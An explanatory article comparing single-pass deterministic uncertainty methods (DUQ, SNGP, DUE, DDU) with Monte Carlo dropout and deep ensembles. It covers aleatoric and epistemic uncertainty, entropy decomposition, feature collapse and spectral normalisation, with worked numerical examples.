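# Single-pass deterministic uncertainty methods compared with Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

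## What are the two kinds of uncertainty, and how do dropout and ensembles measure them?

Uncertainty quantification in deep learning means getting a number from a neural network, along with each prediction, that shows how far to trust it. A network that sorts chest X-rays returns an answer for every image, including images unlike anything in its training data, and a doctor can't tell from the answer alone which images need a second look. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout computes the number by running one trained network many times with random parts switched off and comparing the results. A deep ensemble computes it by comparing the results of several separately trained networks. Deterministic uncertainty methods, or single-pass methods, run one fixed network once and compute the number from that run. The best known are DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU, which date from 2020 and the years just after.

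Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call deep ensembles the gold standard in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, but an ensemble of five networks takes about five times the computing of one. Single-pass methods are meant to provide much of the benefit without the extra computing. The main doubt about them is which kind of uncertainty they detect, since a prediction can be uncertain for two different reasons.

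### Noise in the data and gaps in the knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces the distinction with two examples. The best model of a fair coin gives heads and tails even odds, and further study cannot improve on that. Someone who knows no Swahili might also give even odds on whether *kichwa* means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle the question. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) helped bring the two terms into neural network research.

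*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) illustrates inherent ambiguity with a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. If half of all readers would call it a 1 and half a 7, more training data would not resolve the ambiguity, and the right prediction is a probability of one half for each. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a network trained to tell cats from dogs on 100 dog photographs and one cat photograph. The network fails on many cats even though the photographs are clear, and training it on more cat photographs would fix many of these errors. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives an even harder case, in which a cat-and-dog network is shown a bird. The bird is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input,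 meaning a kind of input absent from the training data.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that the source of uncertainty may not matter if a system must answer immediately. It matters when there is another option, such as declining to answer or collecting more examples. More examples help with cats but not with the hooked stroke. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, but may be unsure of her 20 per cent estimate for another day because she has little data for such days.

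The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes of points overlap when the learner has one measurement per point but separate cleanly when it has two. Similarly, recording the direction of each pen stroke on a tablet might make it possible to distinguish the 1 from the 7, which would remove uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric. This is why the definition specifies data "of the same kind". Gillis and Trappenberg go further and treat the split as a modelling convention, since the same variability can be aleatoric or epistemic depending on the features and the type of model.

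Hüllermeier and Waegeman also divide epistemic uncertainty into two kinds. Approximation uncertainty arises because limited data may not lead the learner to the best network of a given architecture. Model uncertainty, in their narrow sense, arises because the architecture may be unable to represent the truth. MC dropout and deep ensembles compare networks of one architecture, so an error that the architecture causes in all of them produces no disagreement.

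### What one softmax output contains

A classification network ends in a layer that produces one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Scores of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" become 0.88 and 0.12. During training, the cross-entropy loss penalises the network for putting low probability on the correct label.

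This loss is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is best when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) rely on that property in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. If people have labelled hooked strokes as 1 half the time and as 7 the other half, the loss pushes the network towards (0.5, 0.5) on them. A single network can therefore express aleatoric uncertainty, at least on inputs like those it was trained on. It does not capture uncertainty about its own weights, as *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) also states.

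A softmax classifier can be highly confident about inputs far from its training data. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates this with a two-class problem in which the network's score keeps rising as the input moves away from the training examples. Softmax turns the large score into a probability of almost 1, although no training example supports the extrapolation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give real examples of misplaced confidence from EfficientNet, an image classifier, which mislabelled one image "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14 per cent probability and another "stone wall" with 87.63 per cent.

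### A distribution over weights

Training normally delivers one setting of the weights. Other settings would have fitted the training data about as well, and some of them would give different answers for a bird. A Bayesian neural network keeps them all in play. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights before any data, and uses Bayes' rule to turn it into a posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data. To predict, it averages the class probabilities over every weight setting, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

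p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the input, y the class, w the weights and D the training data. A broad posterior means many different networks remain plausible. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows and epistemic uncertainty shrinks.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over the weights of a network of useful size. Bayes' rule requires dividing by the total probability of the training data under all possible weights. This is an integral with as many dimensions as the network has weights, often millions, and it has no exact formula because the network's layers are non-linear. Practical methods therefore replace the posterior with a distribution that is easy to sample, draw a few sets of weights from it, and average the predictions. One common approximation fits a separate bell curve to every weight, which doubles the number of parameters and slows training. The quality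 of the result depends on how close the approximation is and, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress, on whether the prior was sensible.

### MC dropout

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting. At each training step, it sets each unit in certain layers to zero with a fixed probability, often 0.5, which discourages the network from depending on particular combinations of units. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, scale the weights to compensate, and run the whole network once per input.

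Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on when the network makes predictions. For a given input, the computer drops a random set of units, runs the network and records the class probabilities. It repeats this T times on the same input, drawing a new random set each time. The average of the T lists of probabilities is the prediction, and their spread indicates the uncertainty. The trained weights never change, and any network already trained with dropout can produce these estimates without retraining. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs for their plots but found that 10 already gave a reasonable estimate.

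To justify the method theoretically, they treat each random pattern of dropped units as one draw from a distribution over weights. They show that ordinary dropout training brings this distribution as close as it can to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that puts a distribution directly on functions. Under this interpretation, the T runs are samples from an approximate posterior, and averaging them approximates the integral above.

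Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, a small image classifier, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with dropout before the last layer. They then rotated an image of a 1 in twelve steps and ran each version 100 times with dropout still on. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the images in the middle, the softmax value of the winning class varied between runs across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. A single run could have given a confident 5, but the 100 runs together show that this prediction depended mostly on chance, through which units happened to be off.

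Lakshminarayanan and colleagues question the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. They argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, whereas users often fix the dropout rate without consulting the data. They find it more natural to see dropout as an average over many networks that share weights. Gillis and Trappenberg raise a practical concern that the thinned networks all come from one trained set of weights, so they tend to resemble one another, and measuring their disagreement can underestimate the epistemic uncertainty.

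### Deep ensembles

Deep ensembles get their variety from separate training runs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train M copies of one network design, five by default, each with different random starting weights. Each copy trains on the full training set in its own random order, with a proper scoring rule as its loss. Adversarial training, which adds slightly perturbed inputs chosen to raise the loss, is optional. For a new input, each network runs once, and the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the M lists of probabilities.

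Older ensemble methods gave each member a different random resample of the data, but each resample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, and training on fewer distinct examples made the networks worse. Neural networks can differ without resampling because the training loss has many low points, and as Gawlikowski and colleagues explain, random initialisation and data order lead separate training runs to different ones. The members still give similar answers where training examples are plentiful, because they are all fitted to those examples, but their answers diverge elsewhere.

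In 2016, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this on NotMNIST, a set of images of letters in the same format as the MNIST digits. Ensembles trained on digits gave low uncertainty on new digits, and their uncertainty on letters rose as networks were added. MC dropout stayed confident about some of the letters. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Disagreement depends on what the networks have learned to respond to, so they may agree on an unfamiliar input that resembles a familiar one. The main comparison used the entropy of the averaged prediction, which doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so it shows that ensembles flagged letters better but not which kind of uncertainty was responsible.

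Ensembles also improve accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2 per cent with one network to 19.1 with five and 18.7 with ten, so most of the gain came from the first five networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Later work, which Gillis and Trappenberg review, reinterprets them as approximate Bayesian averaging, in which each network represents a separate region of plausible weights. Both dropout and ensembles produce several predictions for each input.

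### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a list of probabilities is. It is the sum of −p ln p over the classes, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. For two classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 2, or about 0.693, when they share it equally. Softmax entropy is the entropy of a single network's output probabilities.

With several predictions there are two ways to apply the formula. One can average the predictions first and take the entropy of the result, which gives the predictive entropy. Or one can take the entropy of each prediction and average those numbers. Averaging probabilities can only spread them out, so the predictive entropy is never smaller than the average entropy. The difference between them is the mutual information:

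predictive entropy = average entropy of the single predictions + mutual information

Researchers usually interpret the left side as total uncertainty, the average entropy as its aleatoric part and the mutual information as its epistemic part. If every plausible network gives a hooked stroke even odds, the uncertainty is aleatoric because the stroke itself is ambiguous, whereas if each network is confident but they contradict one another, the uncertainty is epistemic because it depends on which network is right. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) described this split for Bayesian neural networks, and Smith and Gal applied it to MC dropout. The formulas have since been used in astronomy, in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022), and in self-driving cars, in *Robust Deep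 Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022).

Two predictions on two classes are enough to see it work. All entropies below are in nats.

| The two predictions | Their average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.102 |
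| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same averaged prediction and therefore the same predictive entropy, so the average alone cannot distinguish an ambiguous input from one on which the networks disagree. Mutual information does distinguish them, since it is 0 for the ambiguous input and 0.368 for the disagreement. In the bottom row, the predictions agree and are confident, so every uncertainty measure is low. The values would be just as low if the input were a bird and the classes were cat and dog. Smith and Gal note that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so neither measure detects an input on which all the runs make the same confident mistake.

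Smith and Gal also interpret mutual information as the amount one would learn about the weights from the true label of the input. If the plausible networks already agree, one would learn little from the label. Smith and Gal explain why a simpler score that many researchers use, the variance of the class probabilities from run to run, works well enough. Summed over the classes, this variance is the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. In the second row of the table, the sum is 0.32, close to the mutual information of 0.368.

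The equation is exact, but calling its two parts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is an interpretation, which *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) disputes. One difficulty is that two networks might both give (0.5, 0.5), as in the top row, because neither has learned anything about inputs like this one, and the formula would still assign all 0.693 to the aleatoric part.

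With a single softmax output, the average prediction is that output, so the entropy of the average equals the average entropy and the mutual information is zero for every input. A single-pass method therefore has to get its epistemic score from something other than the class probabilities.

### How researchers test an uncertainty score

Researchers usually have no true uncertainty to compare an estimate with, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out, so they test whether the estimate is useful. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) treat OOD detection, selective prediction and active learning as the standard uses. Calibration, by contrast, checks the probabilities themselves.

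Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether a model gives higher uncertainty scores to inputs from an unfamiliar source than to familiar test inputs, such as letters when the model was trained on digits. Results are usually summarized by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. If two OOD inputs score 0.6 and 0.3 and two familiar ones score 0.4 and 0.1, the OOD input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. Researchers commonly use this test as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty estimates. Benchmarks distinguish near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training classes, from far-OOD inputs, which are plainly different.

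Selective prediction lets a system decline to answer when its uncertainty is high. To evaluate it, the tester discards the most uncertain inputs, measures accuracy on the rest, and repeats this for every rejection rate to plot an accuracy curve. A good uncertainty score ranks the model's mistakes as most uncertain, so they are discarded first. Total uncertainty is the natural score to use, since an ambiguous digit and an unknown animal are both likely to cause errors.

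A network is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence, with more weight on fuller bins. The result depends on how the bins are chosen. A network can be accurate but badly calibrated, or the reverse.

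In active learning, the model starts with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool. In each round, the uncertainty score selects the examples people label next, and methods are compared by how fast accuracy rises. The difference between the two kinds of uncertainty matters here because choosing by predictive entropy can waste money on labelling hooked strokes that no label will clarify. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) selected examples by mutual information instead, years before the deep-learning papers adopted it, and reached a given accuracy with considerably fewer labels than random selection.

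## How can one forward pass show that an input is unfamiliar?

Single-pass methods compute their epistemic score from the network's features, the vector of numbers that the last hidden layer produces just before the softmax output. Running the training set through the trained network gives a cluster of feature vectors for each class. For a new input, the method measures how far the input's features lie from those clusters, or how rare such features are under a simple distribution fitted to them. If the training classes include cats but not birds, the features of a new cat photograph should fall inside the cat cluster, while those of a bird photograph should lie far from every cluster.

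Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), who introduced DDU in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, explain why such a score can stand in for epistemic uncertainty. If the bird is added to the training set, its features become part of a cloud and its score falls, as a measure of missing knowledge should. When they trained the same network architecture on increasing fractions of a digit dataset, feature density rose while softmax entropy stayed roughly level.

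### Distance from the boundary and distance from the data

Softmax confidence can rise as an input moves away from the training data, because the last layer's scores depend on how far the features lie from the boundary between classes. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin et al., 2020), which introduced SNGP, calls a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises steadily as the input moves away from the training data.

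They defend this property with a worst-case argument. Training data carry no information about the labels of unfamiliar inputs, so suppose that nature may attach any labels to them. The prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is then

p(y | x) = p_in(y | x) · P(x is familiar) + (1/K) · P(x is unfamiliar)

where p_in is what the network learned from its data and K is the number of classes. If a cat-and-dog network gives "cat" 0.9 but the input has only a 20 per cent chance of being familiar, the best answer is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.58. The formula is useless without an estimate of familiarity, and distance from the training data is a natural source for one. The argument is deliberately pessimistic. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, acknowledge that a network that knows trucks can still say something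 sensible about a pickup truck.

Deep ensembles are not designed to be uncertain far from their training data. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, the paper that introduced DUQ, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble on the "two moons" problem, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. The ensemble was uncertain only along the line between the crescents and confident everywhere else, however far from the data, because its members had generalised in nearly the same way. DUQ was confident on the crescents and uncertain away from them. The ensemble's result may not carry over to harder problems, and van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that image data allow ensemble members to differ more.

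When inputs are points in a plane, one can measure the distance between them directly, but this works badly for images. For example, a row of four pixels with values 1, 0, 1, 0 forms fine stripes. Its straight-line distance to the same stripes shifted by one pixel (0, 1, 0, 1) is 2, but its distance to a blank grey row (0.5 everywhere) is only 1. Measuring distance between features from a trained network works better because training has already made them respond to what distinguishes the classes, though training can also discard what distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

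### Feature collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues coined the term "feature collapse" for when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. In their example, each input has two values, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a little noise, the label depends only on whether x₁ is positive, so a network can reduce every input to the single feature x₁ without losing accuracy.

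If the network receives the input (1, 1000), its feature is 1, the same as for the ordinary input (1, 0), even though the second value lies a thousand standard deviations from anything in the training data. No distance or density computed from the features can detect the anomaly, because the network has already discarded the second value.

Whether a method should detect an unusual value of x₂ depends on what x₂ measures. A doctor needs to know if a medical measurement is wildly abnormal, but the network is right to discard x₂ if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The labels don't show which case applies, so a method that guards against feature collapse has to assume that changes in the input matter even when the labels give no evidence that they do.

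*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DUE, shows feature collapse in a trained network. The two classes were round blobs of points in a plane, and the test inputs were a grid of unrelated points. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, where a test point that had been far from both blobs landed on top of one of the classes. The paper also proves that when the output layer is a Gaussian process, the training objective rewards collapse, because one of its terms shrinks as the feature vectors line up.

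Something similar happens with images. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and compared the feature densities of digits with those of clothing pictures. The densities overlapped in LeNet and in VGG-16, a deeper network of plain stacked layers. They did not overlap in ResNet-18, which has shortcut connections and was trained under the kind of constraint described below. Because the ResNet differed from the other networks in both architecture and training constraint, the comparison cannot show which of the two prevented the collapse.

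### The bi-Lipschitz constraint

The usual remedy is to limit how far the network may distort distances. Write h(x) for the features of input x and d for a distance between inputs. The bi-Lipschitz constraint requires, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′), with 0 < L₁ < L₂

With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, two inputs that are 10 apart must have features between 5 and 20 apart.

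The lower bound prevents feature collapse by ensuring that different inputs have different features. The network that kept only x₁ violates it for every positive L₁, because (1, 0) and (1, 1000) have features at distance zero. The upper bound keeps the features smooth, so a little noise in an image cannot move its features far. Without it, an ordinary test image could land far from every cloud and be wrongly flagged as unfamiliar, and the classifier would also generalise badly.

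Whether the constraint guarantees a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs depends on the ratio of the two bounds. Suppose every familiar test input lies within distance r of some training input, and an unfamiliar one lies at least D from all of them. In feature space, the familiar input is then at most L₂ · r from the nearest training input, and the unfamiliar one is at least L₁ · D from it. The constraint guarantees a gap between these distances only if D/r is greater than L₂/L₁. With bounds of 0.5 and 2, the unfamiliar input has to be more than four times as far from the training data as the familiar one.

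Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that sensitivity to every change in the input can also reduce classification accuracy, because the network must then represent x₂ even where x₂ is irrelevant to the label.

### The two-sided gradient penalty

DUQ encourages the constraint through an extra term in the training loss:

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1)²

Here K_c is DUQ's score for class c, which is near 1 when the features lie close to that class's centre, and the sum runs over all classes. ∇ₓ denotes the gradient with respect to the input, which lists how fast the sum changes with each pixel. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy. The penalty is called two-sided because it is zero when the gradient has length 1 and grows when the gradient is longer or shorter.

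Training with the gradient penalty takes two rounds of differentiation. The first differentiates the sum of the network's class scores with respect to the input pixels. The penalty depends on the result, so reducing the penalty requires differentiating the whole calculation again, this time with respect to the weights. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' experiments, one pass through the training data took 27 seconds without the penalty and 103 seconds with it. The penalty doesn't slow prediction, because the network makes predictions without computing the gradient.

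A one-sided penalty, which acts only when the gradient is too large, enforces smoothness but doesn't stop a network from mapping every input to the same point, because that mapping is perfectly smooth. On the two moons dataset, DUQ with a one-sided penalty was still confident in regions extending far from the data, much like DUQ with no penalty.

It is less clear why the two-sided version works. A score equal to x₁, for example, has gradient (1, 0), which has length 1, so the penalty is zero even though the score ignores x₂. The penalty requires some sensitivity to the input, but not in every direction. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call their argument speculative. Penalising the gradient of every feature separately would come closer to the real constraint, but it takes a lot of computation, and a faster approximation with random projections gave them unsatisfactory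 results on larger datasets.

Liu and colleagues raise a further objection for residual networks, which dominate image classification. Each block of such a network adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Forcing the gradient of x + g(x) to have length 1 can push g towards zero, so that the block learns only to copy its input.

### Spectral normalisation and skip connections

SNGP, DUE and DDU instead use spectral normalisation, which directly limits how much each layer can stretch its input. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and the spectral norm of W is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5 has a spectral norm of 3, because it stretches the vector (1, 0) by a factor of 3 and no vector by more.

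For large matrices, training code estimates the norm by power iteration. The procedure starts with a random vector of length 1, multiplies it by W, rescales the result to length 1, multiplies that by the transpose of W, and rescales again. Each round turns the vector further towards the direction that W stretches most, and the estimate is the length of W times the vector. For the matrix above, starting from the diagonal direction, the estimate is 2.15 before the first round and 2.999 after. One round per training step is usually enough, because the weights change little between steps and the code reuses the last vector.

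After each weight update, the method replaces W with c · W/σ if the estimate σ is greater than a chosen limit c, and otherwise leaves W unchanged. With c = 0.9, the example matrix's factors shrink to 0.9 and 0.15.

This gives only an upper bound, and the second factor shows that it can even make matters worse, since it shrinks the weak direction along with the strong one. The lower bound comes from the skip connection, the path in a residual block that carries the input x around the layers and adds it to their output. Suppose the layers g can stretch distances by at most α, with α less than 1. Two inputs at distance d enter the block. The skip connection keeps them d apart, and the layers can move them towards each other by at most α · d. The outputs are therefore at least (1 − α) · d apart and at most (1 + α) · d. For a stack of n such blocks, the bounds become

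L₁ = (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + α)ⁿ

Spectral normalisation needs a residual architecture because a plain stack of layers has no path that preserves the distance between inputs. Spectral normalisation needs much less computation than the gradient penalty, since power iteration takes about as much work as one extra example per training step.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5 and 12 blocks, L₁ is about 0.0002 and L₂ about 130. Their ratio is 3¹², so the bounds guarantee that an unfamiliar input is farther from the data in feature space than a familiar one only if it is more than 531,441 times as far away in input space. These are worst cases, and a trained network may preserve distances far better, but the proof does not show that it does.

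Researchers usually set the limit between 3 and 6 because smaller values reduce accuracy, but the proof gives no lower bound when the limit is above 1. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of the features during training, can also stretch distances. The DUE paper reports that it stretched some channels in trained residual networks by a factor of up to about 12, and extends spectral normalisation to cover it.

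### Why it might work on images anyway

In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) found a more basic flaw in the justification. They prove that no function from a space of more dimensions to one of fewer can be bi-Lipschitz, and image classifiers reduce the number of dimensions. For example, a typical Wide ResNet turns a 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph, which contains 3,072 numbers, into 640 features.

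When a network maps 3,072 inputs to 640 features, every image has at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves the features almost unchanged. One can take a small step in such a direction, find a new one, and step again. As the steps get smaller and more numerous, the total distance stays the same while the change in the features shrinks towards zero. Some pairs of very different images must therefore have nearly the same features, however the network was trained.

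Smith and colleagues then examine which differences between inputs survive in residual networks, which shrink images by dropping pixels, typically every second one in each direction. Dropping every second pixel from the stripes 1, 0, 1, 0 leaves 1, 1, the same result as for a plain white row. Fine detail can therefore disappear or become indistinguishable from another pattern, while broad patterns of light and dark remain. So if the residual blocks preserve differences in these broad patterns (low frequencies), those differences reach the final features.

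Their main theorem gives a condition for this. Write H for a filter that keeps only the low frequencies, and let the layers g of a block stretch distances by at most L, with L below 1. Then

‖H f(x) − H f(y)‖ ≥ (1 − L) · ‖H x − H y‖

provided that low frequencies dominate the difference between x and y. The proof goes through the block layer by layer. A convolution rescales each frequency separately, and batch normalisation rescales whole channels, so neither mixes frequencies. The ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, does mix them, but it spreads them out, so it cannot enlarge a low-frequency difference that already dominates. The skip connection then supplies the lower bound as before.

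The condition has to hold at every block. Smith and colleagues do not prove that it does, but they checked it on trained networks. In FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, it held for 86 per cent of the raw images but for as few as 18 per cent after the first block. Even so, the low-frequency contraction that the theorem needs held for every pair they tested on three datasets, as long as the limit was below 1. With looser limits it sometimes failed. At a limit of 6, it held for only 55 per cent of pairs in the first block of a network trained on digits.

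These checks support the view that residual networks roughly preserve distances for broad patterns, but they give less support to spectral normalisation. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the contraction held for every pair even in networks without normalisation. Normalisation also did not improve OOD detection. With photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, the networks without it reached an average AUROC of 0.956, and the normalised ones between 0.917 and 0.941, with a spread between runs of up to 0.03.

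Smith and colleagues also searched for images that break the property. Their search starts from an image and takes random steps, adjusting each one so that the features hardly change. It found pairs of images that were far apart but had features close together. Some of these pairs differed mainly in low frequencies, where the theory suggests the property should hold. Inserting filters after every block to enforce the condition eliminated the low-frequency examples but sharply reduced accuracy. Natural images seldom show such collapse, but an adversary could search for it.

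The 2022 SNGP paper aims for approximate preservation of distance. It accepts that strict preservation is impossible in such networks and probably undesirable, because too tight a limit pushes each block towards merely copying its input.

Liu and colleagues define d, the distance to preserve, as one that reflects meaning, so for sentences it would compare what they mean rather than how many words differ. Spectral normalisation instead controls straight-line distance, which for images is pixel distance. By that measure, two striped images, one shifted, were further apart than a striped image and a grey blank. The network can still learn to weight some differences more than others within the bounds, but the constraint does not favour meaningful differences. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, suspect that this explains why stronger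 regularisation did not reliably improve uncertainty estimates in their experiments.

### Other ways to keep information, and two kinds of score

Postels and colleagues sort single-pass methods by how they prevent feature collapse and how they turn features into a score. To prevent collapse, some methods use a gradient penalty or spectral normalisation to make features distance-aware. Others make features informative by requiring them to retain more about the input than they need to predict the labels, which doesn't involve choosing a distance.

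Contrastive learning does this by showing the network two altered copies of each image, for example cropped or recoloured, and training it to match the copies with each other and tell them apart from all other images. To succeed, the network must learn features that capture what is particular to each image. The approach works with any architecture and often improves accuracy, but it needs very large batches and alterations that suit the task. Reconstruction adds a second network that must rebuild the input from the features during training. It is general and takes little computation, but it only encourages the features to keep information, without guaranteeing that they will.

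Invertible networks use only layers that can be run backwards, which guarantees that no information about the input is lost before the final classification. Because they cannot discard pixels, they use a lot of memory and are hard to train. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried one as the base for DUQ. It worked on the two moons dataset, but on images they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty. A residual network without downsampling is also invertible if each residual branch has a Lipschitz constant below 1, so such a network belongs to both the distance-aware and informative groups. PostNet, another informative method, trains a density model for each class together with the classifier and rewards features that spread out.

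The uncertainty score can be discriminative or generative. A discriminative score comes from the prediction itself, using a distance-based output layer in place of the softmax. A generative score comes from a separate density model of the training features, and uncertainty is high where the density is low. This model is either a Gaussian mixture, with one bell-shaped component per class, or a normalising flow, which is more flexible and transforms a simple distribution through invertible steps.

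| Features | Discriminative score | Generative score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-aware | DUQ (distance to class centres); SNGP, DUE (Gaussian process) | DDU (Gaussian mixture) |
| Informative | none | DCU (contrastive) and MIR (reconstruction), both with a Gaussian mixture; PostNet and invertible networks (normalising flow) |

One cell is empty because the distance-based output layers assume that distances between features mean something, and informative training does not ensure that.

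Postels and colleagues question the generative scores in particular. Features contain information irrelevant to whether a prediction is right, so an unusual feature vector doesn't necessarily mean that a mistake is likely. Making the features more informative may worsen this problem. In the extreme, it reproduces a known failure of density models trained directly on images, which can assign high densities to kinds of images they weren't trained on. A density score also depends on one fixed set of weights, so it leaves out the disagreement between plausible networks that dropout and ensembles are meant to measure.

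## How do DUQ, SNGP and DUE turn distance into an uncertainty score?

DUQ, SNGP and DUE keep a classifier's feature layers and replace its output layer with one that responds to distance in feature space. DUQ compares the features with a learned centre for each class. SNGP and DUE use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its data, and they reduce its computation in different ways.

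### DUQ and its class centroids

Van Amersfoort and colleagues designed DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) to find and reject OOD inputs in a single pass. DUQ revives the radial basis function network, a 1990s design that classifies an input by its distance to a stored centre for each class. Researchers had soon abandoned that design for softmax because the centres were unstable during training and the gradients became too small to learn from.

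In DUQ, each class c has a centroid e_c, which is a vector of n numbers, and a weight matrix W_c, which converts the network's features f(x) into n numbers that can be compared with the centroid. The comparison uses a radial basis function kernel, a measure of similarity that depends only on distance:

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

The kernel value is 1 when the converted features equal the centroid, and it falls towards 0 as they move away, at a rate set by the length scale σ. The value is 0.61 when the typical difference per coordinate is σ, 0.14 when it is 2σ, and 0.01 when it is 3σ.

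Each class has its own weight matrix, so its kernel can ignore features irrelevant to that class while the shared layers keep them for other classes. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose this design to reduce feature collapse.

DUQ predicts the class with the largest kernel value and uses that value as its score. A low score means that the input is far from every centroid and the prediction is uncertain. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) subtracts the score from 1 so that the result rises with uncertainty.

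For example, suppose a cat-and-dog network has n = 2 and σ = 0.5, and its weight matrices leave the features unchanged. Then 2nσ² is 1, and the kernel value is e raised to minus the squared distance. The cat centroid is at (2, 0) and the dog centroid is at (0, 2).

| Input | Features | Squared distance to cat | Squared distance to dog | Kernel value, cat | Kernel value, dog | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
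| Cat photograph | (1.8, 0.1) | 0.05 | 6.85 | 0.951 | 0.001 | 0.951 |
| Bird photograph | (0.5, −1) | 3.25 | 9.25 | 0.039 | 0.0001 | 0.039 |

DUQ labels both photographs "cat" because the cat centroid is nearer to both, but the bird's score of 0.039 shows that its label is unreliable. DUQ's kernel values don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low at once. Softmax would hide the bird's low score because it forces the class probabilities to add up to 1. Dividing the bird's two kernel values by their sum, for instance, would give "cat" a probability of 99.8 per cent.

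### How DUQ learns

The training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With y_c equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss for one example is

L = −Σ_c [y_c ln K_c + (1 − y_c) ln(1 − K_c)]

For the correct class, the logarithm in the loss cancels the kernel's exponential, leaving the squared distance to the centroid divided by 2nσ². This loss is 0.05 for the cat photograph in the example above, and would be 3.25 for a cat photograph with the bird's features. Its gradient is largest for the examples furthest from the centroid, whereas the kernel itself is almost flat at large distances, which explains why older networks of this kind had vanishing gradients.

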